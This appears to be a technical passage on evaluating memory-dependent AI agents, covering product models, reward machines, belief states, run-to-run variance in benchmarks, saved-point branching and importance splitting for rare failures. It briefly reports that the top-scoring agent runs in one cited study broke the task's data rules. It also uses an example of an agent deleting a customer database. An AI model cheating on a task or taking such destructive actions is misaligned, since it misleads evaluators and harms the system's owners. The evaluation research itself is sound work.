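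Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give an example in which memory helps. An agent starts between two rooms with just enough moves to explore both. If it remembers where it has been, it can visit one room and then the other. A memoryless agent has to choose at random each time it is in the middle, and if it chooses each room with equal probability, it visits the same room twice in half of its runs. Averaged over many runs, both agents visit the two rooms equally often. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy for covering the environment in a single run is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. An evaluator who measures coverage in single runs may therefore be unable to compute the best possible score to compare the agent with.

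### Where the counterpart comes from

The transition model doesn't contain the agent's occupancies, so the evaluator estimates them by running the agent with its normal transcript. For each state-action pair, the evaluator adds up γᵗ over every step t at which the pair occurs, across all runs, and divides by the number of runs. Dividing a pair's occupancy by the total occupancy of its state estimates the probability that the agent's memoryless counterpart takes that action in that state. The Bellman expectation equation then gives an estimate of the counterpart's score.

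An evaluator who wants an average can therefore pool a history-dependent agent's actions by state. With 100 runs of the agent that reacts to loud errors, the standard error of the score computed this way is about 0.004, compared with 0.026 for the average of the raw scores. However, the actions must come from ordinary runs. If loud errors were rare but the evaluator queried the agent equally often after loud and quiet errors, the estimated counterpart would force too often.

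The counterpart is valid only for the starting distribution in those runs, as the RL Theory lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* warn. If a sandbox episode starts with two moves left, the agent hasn't seen an error yet, so it follows the best plan and scores 0.90, while the counterpart still chooses at random and scores 0.85.

The counterpart is also valid only for one environment. If a software update makes every error message loud, the agent always forces its second fix and its score falls from 0.925 to 0.90. The transition table stays the same, so a calculation with the old counterpart still gives 0.925.

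Changing the transition probabilities can also make the memoryless counterpart wrong, because it changes how often each history leads to a state. Suppose an agent starts by reading the log in half of its runs and trying a careful fix in the other half. With two moves left, it forces if a fix has just failed and is careful if it has just read the log. Its counterpart forces with probability 1/3 in that state. If careful fixes worked 90% of the time instead of 50%, fewer would fail and the correct probability would be 1/11. The evaluator has to run a history-dependent agent again after every such change, but can reuse a memoryless agent's action probabilities if the prompts stay the same.

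The calculation also assumes that every episode starts with the same memory, but some agents keep notes from one episode to the next. If the sandbox agent saved a note after its first loud error and forced its first fix in every later episode, its expected score would start at 0.925 and fall towards 0.80. Occupancies averaged over the first hundred episodes would not match those of any particular episode, and would overestimate the score in later ones.

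### Which questions need whole histories

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates goals that depend only on occupancies from goals that depend on the probabilities of whole runs. Evaluation questions fall into the same two classes, and a small change in wording can move a question from one to the other. For example, the evaluator can calculate from occupancies that 86% of all actions taken by an always-careful sandbox agent are optimal. Averaging the percentage of optimal actions in each run instead gives 92%, which depends on how the mistakes are distributed among long and short runs.

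| Occupancies are enough | Whole histories are needed |
|---|---|
| Expected total reward | Variance of the score, or the average of the worst 5% of runs |
| Probability of ending in a given final state | Probability that an event that can recur happens at least once |
| Expected number of shortcuts | Whether the agent takes shortcuts consistently within a run |
| Average number of steps | Probability of meeting a deadline, if the state doesn't include the time |
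| Expected loss from each kind of mistake | Whether one mistake makes another more likely |
| Share of optimal actions across all runs together | Share of optimal actions in each run, averaged over runs |
| Expected number of repairs | Whether the agent read the log before a repair, if the state doesn't record it |

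## Enlarging the state to include memory, hidden facts and past events

Evaluators can answer many questions about whole histories by adding facts about the past to each state. An *augmented state* combines an environment state with the past facts needed to restore the Markov property. Backward induction, linear equations and model checkers such as Storm then work as before, but each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

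### The whole history as a state

The whole history always works as a state because it includes everything the agent has seen and done. But if an agent has four actions, each with three possible outcomes, every step has 12 possible combinations of action and outcome, so there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible histories of ten steps.

A deterministic agent takes only one action after any given history, so only the outcomes vary, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. Any text the agent writes adds no more histories, because the earlier outcomes determine the text too. To follow every history, the evaluator has to query the agent at each point where it must act. This takes 29,524 queries, or about eight hours at one second each. An agent that might take any of the four actions would need 5.6 billion queries, or 178 years. The method becomes impractical even for the deterministic agent at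 20 steps, which allow 3.5 billion histories.

### Agents with a limited memory

Most differences between histories have no effect on what an agent does. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore describe an agent by the summary z that it carries from one step to the next, which they call the agent state. After an action a and a new observation y′, a fixed rule updates the summary, and the agent chooses its next action from the summary alone:

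$$z' = \phi(z, y', a), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z').$$

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes language-model agents in nearly the same way, with an update rule that consists of the software that manages the model's context and any external stores.

The simplest limited memory is a *window* of recent steps. With four actions and three outcomes, a window of two steps has 144 possible contents. Every language model has such a window because its context has a maximum length, but this window is too large to help an evaluator. A context of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible contents.

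An agent may instead have an explicit memory that a program updates. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) models the program around a language model as a state, a function that turns this state into a prompt, and a function that computes the next state from the model's reply. The model's reply probabilities then determine the probability of each next state. An evaluator can list all the states if the program stores only a few fields, such as the number of failed attempts and the result of the last test. Storing the transcript makes each state a whole history again.

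Some agents are recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a list of numbers that changes at every step. There are too many possible lists to treat each as a state, so the evaluator groups similar ones. For each group, the evaluator records which action the network takes and which group follows each observation. This produces a *finite-state controller*, an agent whose memory has a finite number of states. The controller matches the network exactly only if all the lists in each group lead to the same actions, now and after any later sequence of observations. Otherwise the controller's exact score only approximates the network's, and the evaluator should compare the controller and the network on fresh runs.

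Some agents have no exact finite controller. Vardhan's *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* shows that a deterministic agent has one only if its histories fall into finitely many groups of this kind. An agent that forces a fix whenever loud errors outnumber quiet ones has no such controller if its runs have no length limit, because the difference between the two counts can grow without bound.

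Evaluators can also build small state machines from records of an agent's runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues (2026) built machines with 7 to 43 states that could replay nearly all the behaviour in held-out runs. However, a machine that allowed every action at every point could replay any run, so good replay doesn't show that the action probabilities are right.

### Joining the agent's memory to the environment

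To evaluate an agent with a listed memory, the evaluator pairs each environment state s with each memory state z. This construction is the *product* of the agent and the environment. Its transition probabilities are

$$P(s',z' \mid s,z) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid z) \sum_{y'} P(s',y' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[z' = \phi(z,y',a)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the observation y′ changes the memory from z to z′, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator needs the joint probability of the next state and the observation, because an observation can affect the agent without affecting the environment.

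The sandbox agent that forces its second fix after a loud error needs to remember only the latest error and the number of moves left. Working backwards through the product gives its values:

| Moves left | Latest error | Agent's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loud or quiet | Forced | 0.80 |
| 2 | Loud | Forced | 0.80 |
| 2 | Quiet | Careful | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90 |
| 3 | None yet | Careful | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.925 |

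Unlike the memoryless model, the product model remains valid when the environment changes. If an update makes the environment report every error, the evaluator changes one observation probability and computes the correct new score of 0.90 without querying the agent again.

The number of pairs is at most the number of environment states times the number of memory states. Orchard's 22,469 states and a memory with 144 states would give about 3.2 million pairs, which a computer can handle. The evaluator can start from the initial pair and add only the pairs that a run can reach, as COOL-MC does for the agents it checks.

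### Classifying agents by their memory

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying agents by the kind of memory their software allows. An evaluator could then tell from an agent's design which calculations are possible.

| Memory that lasts between steps | Resulting model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum size | Finite Markov chain or MDP | A booking agent that fills in a destination, date and budget |
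| A stack, where only the newest item is accessible | Probabilistic pushdown system | A manager that delegates a subtask and resumes when it finishes |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and rewrite anywhere | Equivalent to a general-purpose computer | An agent that keeps adding files and rereading them |

No algorithm can determine, for every agent with unlimited storage, whether a run will reach a given state. A limit on steps, tokens or storage makes the question decidable. The same loop of reasoning and tool calls has finitely many states if it rereads only a fixed window of its history, but not if its notes can grow without limit. Several agents with small memories are together equivalent to a general-purpose computer if they share an unlimited store.

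In practice, I expect the size of the state space to stop an evaluator long before undecidability does, because real tests nearly always have a time or token limit. The classification also needs a stronger condition to support exact probabilities. Koohestani and colleagues let an evaluator merge two situations if the software allows the same transitions from both. The agent that reacts to loud errors can choose either fix after either kind of error, so this condition would let the evaluator merge the two cases. But the agent's probability of choosing each fix depends on the kind of error, so a single set of probabilities can't describe both cases.

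### Rules about the order of events

Suppose the server's owner adds a rule that the agent must back up the data before doing anything that might delete it. In the sandbox, only a forced fix can delete data. The agent gets a new action, making a backup, which always succeeds and uses one move. A run scores 1 only if the agent repairs the configuration without forcing a fix before it has made a backup.

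An *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state when certain events occur, can keep track of whether the agent has obeyed the rule:

| Current state | After a backup | After a careful fix | After a forced fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | Backed up | No backup | Rule broken |
| Backed up | Backed up | Backed up | Backed up |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The evaluator adds the automaton's state to each environment state, then computes the optimal values as usual. The value is 0 once the agent has broken the rule.

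| Moves left | Best value without a backup | Best value with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Cannot occur |

With three moves left, the agent can back up immediately, or try a careful fix and back up only if it fails. Both plans score 0.90, so the rule lowers the best possible score by 0.05. The previous best plan (careful, careful, forced) now scores 0.75 because its forced fix breaks the rule. The always-careful agent still scores 0.875.

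Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, generalise this method. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also determines the reward for each step. It requires a labelling function L, which lists the relevant events in a step, such as "made a backup". In their example, a robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Its reward is *non-Markovian* if the state contains only the robot's location, because arriving at the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. If u is the machine's state and δ is its update rule, the product has transition probabilities

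$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each step in the environment determines the machine's next state, so the machine adds no randomness. A machine with three states therefore at most triples both the number of states and the number of transitions. But five such machines, each tracking a different rule, can multiply the number of states by 243. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) points out that learning algorithms perform poorly if they treat this large combination of environment and machines as an ordinary MDP and ignore its structure.

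Reward machines can express any rule that a finite automaton can check, but they can't count without limit. Checking that an agent deletes exactly as many temporary files as it creates requires a counter. If the agent can never have more than 100 such files at once, 101 states for the count and one for a violation are enough.

If nobody has written down the reward rule, an evaluator may be able to learn it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) describes an algorithm that infers the reward machine by experiment, and suggests that tasks with non-Markovian rewards may be more common in practice than tasks with Markovian ones.

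The evaluator can track the machine's state without showing it to the agent. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds this state to the agent's observations, which makes the studied tasks Markovian for the agent as well. In an evaluation, adding information such as "you have already made a backup" to the prompt would change the policy under test. Adding it is fair only if the agent will also receive it when deployed.

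Recording past events can also make the memoryless counterpart more useful. The agent that tosses one coin to decide whether to take a shortcut in both tasks or in neither has a 0.5 probability of taking at least one, but its counterpart gave 0.75. The evaluator can correct this by adding to the state a yes-or-no entry for whether the agent has already taken a shortcut. In the second task, the agent always takes the shortcut if the entry is yes and never takes it if the entry is no. The new counterpart does the same, so it gives the correct probability. The evaluator doesn't need to record the agent's memory of its coin toss.

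### Hidden facts and belief states

In the earlier sandbox, a careful fix always works on half of all configurations and never on the other half, while a forced fix works with probability 0.8 on both kinds. Suppose the agent has one repair attempt left and can first run a free diagnostic test, which identifies the kind of configuration correctly 80% of the time.

Let b be the probability that a careful fix will work, given everything the agent has seen. A favourable test result has probability 0.8 if a careful fix would work and 0.2 if it wouldn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

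$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

A belief of 0.5 rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after one favourable result and to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, after a second. Each favourable result multiplies the odds by four and each unfavourable one divides them by four, so one of each returns the belief to 0.5. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If rerunning the test would only repeat the same error, the second result should leave the belief at 0.8.

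Treating the belief as the state restores the Markov property, so the planner can find the best score. Without testing, the agent does best by forcing the fix, which scores 0.80. One test doesn't help, because even after a favourable result, a careful fix is only as likely to work as a forced one. With two tests, the best plan is to try a careful fix if both results are favourable and force the fix otherwise, which raises the score to 0.848. An agent that could see the kind of configuration would score 0.90.

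This example is easy because the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable results. In general, a belief assigns a probability to every combination of hidden facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. The number of possible plans also grows quickly, because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. With four actions and three possible observations, a three-step plan contains 13 choices, so there are 4¹³ (about 67 million) three-step plans. There are about 10²⁴ four-step plans.

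Planning algorithms can rule out many plans without checking each one, but the general problem remains hard. Deciding whether any policy can reach a given score within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps.

When an evaluator can't calculate the best achievable score exactly, they can calculate bounds on it. In *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Zhang and Liu imagine an oracle that tells the agent which region of the state space it is in. They solve this easier problem and use the solution to construct a policy for the original one. Since extra information can't lower the best achievable score, the best score with the oracle is an upper bound on the best score without it. The score of any policy that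 doesn't use the oracle is a lower bound.

### Scoring an agent when the evaluator sees more

Scoring a fixed agent is much easier than finding the best one, provided that the evaluator knows the hidden facts and can list the agent's possible memory states. Each state in the evaluator's model pairs an environment state, which includes the hidden facts, with a memory state. The evaluator does not need to track beliefs about the hidden facts, because the agent's policy already determines how it responds to each observation.

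For the diagnostic test, the evaluator can score an agent separately on each kind of configuration and average the results:

| Agent with two tests | Careful fix always works | Careful fix never works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a careful fix if the latest test is favourable | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Tries a careful fix only if both tests are favourable | 0.928 | 0.768 | 0.848 |

Sinha and Mahajan call this evaluation straightforward, because it takes one linear equation for each pair of hidden state and memory state. Finding the best agent with a given memory is harder. The guarantee that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal applies only when the agent's state is Markov. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of cells, some of which look alike but require different actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that counts its steps can earn 10, but a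 deterministic agent that reacts only to its current observation can earn at most about 4.0. In another example, the agent observes nothing, and the best policy without a memory or clock picks randomly between two actions, taking one of them with probability 0.39. An evaluator who compares a forgetful agent only with deterministic, memoryless policies may therefore set the standard too low.

### When a summary is good enough

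An *information state* is a summary of the history that loses nothing a planner needs. If σ(h) is the summary of history h, it must satisfy two conditions for every history and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] = \hat r(\sigma(h),a), \qquad P(z' \mid h,a) = \hat P(z' \mid \sigma(h),a).$$

A summary of the history is *sufficient* if it predicts the next reward and the next summary as well as the full history does. Dynamic programming on sufficient summaries finds the optimal value. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, also give a version in which the summary predicts the next observation and has a step-by-step update rule.

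A belief state always meets these conditions, but a window of recent steps usually doesn't. In the diagnostic example, suppose the summary contains only the latest test result. It is then the same after two favourable results as after an unfavourable result followed by a favourable one, although a careful fix works with probability 0.94 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones is sufficient. After 100 tests, it has only 101 possible values, while there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of results.

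A summary that is sufficient for planning may not predict what an agent will do. In the sandbox with loud and quiet errors, the number of moves left is enough to find the best plan, but it doesn't predict the choices of an agent that reacts to loud errors. To evaluate that agent exactly, the summary must also determine its action probabilities.

An *approximate information state* meets the two conditions with some error. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted reward, and D the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next summary. For an agent that acts only on the summary, Sinha and Mahajan give a bound that, for errors of constant size, amounts to

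$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma D\,(\hat V_{\max} - \hat V_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here V is the agent's true expected score, and V̂, which ranges from V̂_min to V̂_max, is the score calculated from the summaries. A policy that a planner chooses using an approximate summary can score below the best possible score by up to twice a bound of this form.

Small errors can make the guarantee very weak. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, values range from 0 to 1, the reward error ε is 0.01 and the distance D is 0.02. The calculated score may then be wrong by up to 0.28, and a policy chosen with the summary may be up to 0.56 below the optimum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first bound is almost 3, which is too large to constrain a score between 0 and 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but ε and D must cover every possible history, so an evaluator can't establish them from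 a sample of runs.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound on the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. A worst-case bound is closer to what an evaluator needs for safety questions, although the paper's examples are small.

### Agents built around an explicit state

Developers can make an agent easier to evaluate by giving it a compact state from the start. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent's memory and its choice of actions together. In one of their examples, a chatbot needs context from earlier in the conversation to interpret the answer "yes". It could store the user's intent and the status of the dialogue instead of the whole conversation.

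Kar and colleagues train the memory to increase reward, whereas earlier methods trained it to predict observations. Their method outperformed two predictive methods in tests on five environments. A memory trained this way may be poorly suited to predicting what the environment will do. But if it has a manageable number of states, an evaluator can still combine it with a known environment and calculate the agent's score.

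Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, apply a similar idea to language models. Instead of appending each action to a growing history, their system uses the action to update an explicit state, and the model sees only the new state. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on three kinds of logic puzzle, with these success rates:

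| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions | 92.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Explicit state | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

An evaluator can query such a model once per state, as in the model-checking experiments, and the result describes the agent as it runs. This advantage depends on the part of the system that updates the state. In the puzzle experiments, Yuan and Xie trained a separate model to predict the next state, and any errors it makes are part of the agent's behaviour. The results also come from one small model on puzzles whose full state is easy to write down. In ordinary office work, it is much less clear what the state should contain.

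### Summaries that a language model writes

Many agents shorten their history by having a language model summarise it. Nothing guarantees that such a summary is sufficient, because the model may leave out a fact that matters later, either when it first writes the summary or when it rewrites it.

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, measured this in agents that use websites. One type of agent rewrote its memory at every step. When the website rejected an invalid action, the agent recorded the error message, but the message soon disappeared:

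| Steps after the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the message still in memory | 100% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

This agent repeated an invalid action 1.95 times on average after the action was first rejected. In another task, it had to name every reviewer who mentioned a screen's resistance to fingerprints. It recorded the first reviewer correctly, lost that name when it added the second, and answered with only the second.

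AMBER avoids such losses by letting the agent add notes but never change or delete them. This reduced the average number of repeats to 1.29 and, with a 9-billion-parameter model, raised the success rate from 32.8% to 36.9%. More carefully prepared training data raised the rewriting agent's success rate to 35.6%, so rewriting can work nearly as well if the model learns what to keep.

A permanent note is useful only if the agent writes down the right facts. Before any training on these tasks, the same 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 34.2% of runs with its full history but in only 21.8% with its own notes. Permanent notes also make the memory grow. By step 30, AMBER's prompts contained about 7,400 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the rewriting agent and 90,000 for an agent given the full history.

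Some proofs that a written memory can replace the full history assume that the memory omits nothing relevant. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) replaces a search agent's history with a store of facts that the agent extracts from search results. An appendix proves that the resulting process is Markov and preserves the optimal value, but the proof assumes that the store contains everything in the history that helps to predict future search results and rewards. The proof doesn't apply if the agent fails to record a relevant fact.

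An insufficient summary limits how well the agent can act, but it doesn't prevent an exact evaluation. If the agent sees only the summary and its latest observation, the evaluator can treat both as the agent's memory and add them to the environment's state. Because the model could write an enormous number of different summaries, each with some probability, the evaluator might group them by whether they mention a failed fix. The evaluation is then exact only if the agent acts the same way, and updates its memory the same way, for all summaries in a group.

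The matched-state test can reveal a bad grouping if the two histories being compared are summaries from the same group. But agreement on a sample of pairs doesn't prove that the whole group is safe to merge. For an agent like Codex, which stores part of its shortened history encrypted, an outside evaluator can't read the summaries to group them.

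## Estimating scores by running whole histories

If an agent's memory has too many possible contents to list or group, the evaluator can run the agent through complete episodes and average the scores. Each episode produces one whole history, drawn with the same probability as in ordinary use, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the agent's expected score. Researchers in software verification call this *statistical model checking*. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), it avoids the explosion in the number of states and doesn't rely on the memoryless property. Every run has to start from the same conditions, including any notes the agent keeps between episodes.

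### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs for any agent in any environment, as long as the runs are independent and the scores lie between 0 and 1. If V̂ is the average score over n runs and V is the true expected score, then

$$P\big(|\hat V - V| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so that number is the same for the six states of the repair sandbox as for a computer full of files. It rises quickly as the allowed error shrinks, from 738 runs for an error of 0.05 to 1.8 million for an error of 0.001.

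The inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, so it usually gives a larger number of runs than necessary. The coin-flipping agent's score has a variance of 0.125, so the usual normal approximation gives about 4,800 runs for an error of 0.01. Using the optimal value function to remove luck would cut this to about 230.

A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If an agent fails each run with probability p, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that fails once in 200 runs on average would pass such a test 22% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

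### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in coding agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested agents built from three models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each configuration ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then worded the next thought differently. The agent went on to search different files in each run and succeeded in only one.

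This much variation is unsurprising. If each of the 500 tasks were an independent coin toss, the total score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The measured standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, so the outcomes of many tasks must vary between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

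Smaller studies found the same thing. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other, with both runs at temperature 0. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test points had mixed results over five identical runs.

Studies differ on whether better models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models at diagnosing the causes of software failures. Three passes of the same agent with the weaker model, Luna, scored 62%, 69% and 76%. The share of cases with mixed results was 32% to 36% for Luna and 7% to 8% for the stronger model, Sol. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their consistency measure averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where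 p̂ is the share of successful runs. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, so a weak model can score well on tasks that are far too hard for it.

Evaluators need more runs to detect smaller differences between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that running each agent nine times over the whole benchmark gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts at individual tasks, for each agent.

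A single task can need just as many repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical spread in scores between identical runs was larger than the range of the six average scores. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons of the agents would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The seven highest scores came from runs that broke the task's rules about data, so an evaluator who looked only at the best scores would have rewarded cheating.

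### How many runs benchmarks use

Bjarnason and colleagues describe one run per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. *FlyAOC* (2026) names SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks that report scores without confidence intervals. Readers often can't tell how many runs a score is based on. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed their inference settings, which include how the researchers combined repeated runs.

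Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They couldn't separate run-to-run variation from the effect of a particular combination of task, model and scaffold, because so few runs repeated the same combination. They also found that adding similar tasks can't remove all the uncertainty. Because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, even infinitely many such tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

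Repeated runs are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations, of which four use one run per task, three use three, and two use five. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks with three runs each, and run-to-run variation alone can give a score from those 198 runs a standard error of up to 3.6 points. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but its science questions are much cheaper to repeat than a long task with tools.

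### Branching from a saved point

An evaluator who can reset the sandbox to any point in a run can also find where the run went wrong. The evaluator saves the run after some history h, continues it many times with fresh randomness, and averages the scores. This average estimates V^π(h), the value of h when the agent continues as usual. To estimate the value of an action, the evaluator carries it out at the saved point and then lets the agent continue in the same way.

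The result can differ from a planner's. Take the always-careful agent in the sandbox and save a run with two moves left:

| Next action | Value if the agent then acts as usual | Value if it then acts optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Forced | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A planner prefers the careful fix because it assumes the agent will force the last one. This agent won't, so it would do better to force now. The middle column is the right one for deciding when to intervene in this agent's runs, and the last column for judging whether the action was a mistake. The gap of 0.05 in the middle column takes about 560 continuations of each action to reach twice its standard error.

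Writing a forced action into a language model's transcript can create a history that the model would never produce. It is safer to query the model repeatedly at the saved point and use the alternatives it chooses. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that similarly tries several actions at a saved point, runs each to the end and compares the results.

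In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used branching to study 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran eight continuations from points spread along each run. Where the success rate dropped sharply between two points, they tested the points in between. They raised the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

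They then asked four language models to find the first mistake in each failed run. In 66% of the answers that named a step, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at that step. This figure is probably too high, because most of the estimates used only 16 continuations from each side of the step. With so few, an action that lowered the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.45 would still show no drop about a third of the time. Even so, restarting at the point indicated by the measured values raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a language model had named lowered it slightly.

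### What a saved point must contain

For a history-dependent agent, the saved point must include the agent's full context and memory as well as the environment. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this joint state as (e, h), where e is the environment and h is the context that the agent's software retains. If the evaluator restores only the conversation, it may show that the agent installed a package that is no longer there. Restoring only the working folder causes the same problem when the agent has changed files elsewhere.

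The system saves the whole disk and the matching context after each turn. It doesn't save mid-turn because the model may request several tool calls at once. After the first call runs, the environment has changed but the model hasn't received any results, so no context matches that state. The system also forbids background processes, so all the environment state it needs to save is on the disk.

Agents that use a browser need more than this, since part of the state is in the memory of running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving that memory too, and checking that observations and task results are the same before and after restoring the state. According to its appendix, these checks don't prove that the two states are equivalent, especially if the task involves outside services that the evaluator can't reset.

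Some evaluators instead rebuild the environment by repeating the recorded commands. Shen and colleagues did this for 94 runs and compared each command's output and the changed files with the original record. 70 runs matched, and the other 24 failed because they printed values that change every time. The team excluded those 24, so its results may not apply to tasks with unpredictable output.

The evaluator must also keep branched runs out of the agent's average score. SPROUT, for example, produces more successful runs for training by using feedback from a task's tests to return to promising points in failed attempts. This raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved on one benchmark from 46.9% to 82.3%. The higher figure measures the model together with a search that uses test results, so it doesn't estimate how often the model succeeds alone.

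### Estimating rare failures in stages

Suppose an agent that maintains servers deletes a customer database in 1 of 10,000 runs. Ten thousand ordinary runs have a 37% chance of including no deletions, and estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million runs. *Importance splitting* reduces the computation needed by dividing the path to the failure into stages.

The stages could be obtaining an administrator password, logging in to the live server, switching off the backups and deleting the database. If every failing run passes through these levels in order, the probability of failure is a product:

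$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\,P(L_3 \mid L_2)\,P(L_4 \mid L_3).$$

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each of four levels from the one before, so that it reaches the last level in 1 of 10,000 runs. The evaluator first runs the agent from the start and saves each run at the point where it reaches the first level. The evaluator then starts a second batch from saved points chosen at random and measures how often the agent reaches the second level. After doing the same for the other two levels, the evaluator multiplies the four success rates to estimate the chance of reaching the last level. If all the saved points at a level are about equally likely to lead to the next one, 3,600 partial runs per stage give an estimate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. This takes 14,400 partial runs in total, while the same precision would take about a million complete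 runs.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) calls this version Fixed Effort. In another version, RESTART, the evaluator splits a run into several copies whenever the run reaches a new level and merges copies that fall back below it. In both versions, the copies need fresh randomness, because a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment would repeat the same continuation.

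The method's efficiency depends on the choice of levels. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) illustrates splitting with a neutron passing through a shield, where the distance travelled gives natural levels. An agent's run has no such scale, so the evaluator needs a score for how close each history is to failure. For a history-dependent agent, this score may have to include information from the transcript. In the sandbox, with two moves left, the agent that reacts to loud errors has a 0.2 probability of destroying the data after a loud error and 0.1 after a quiet one. A score based only on the environment's state would be the same for both histories.

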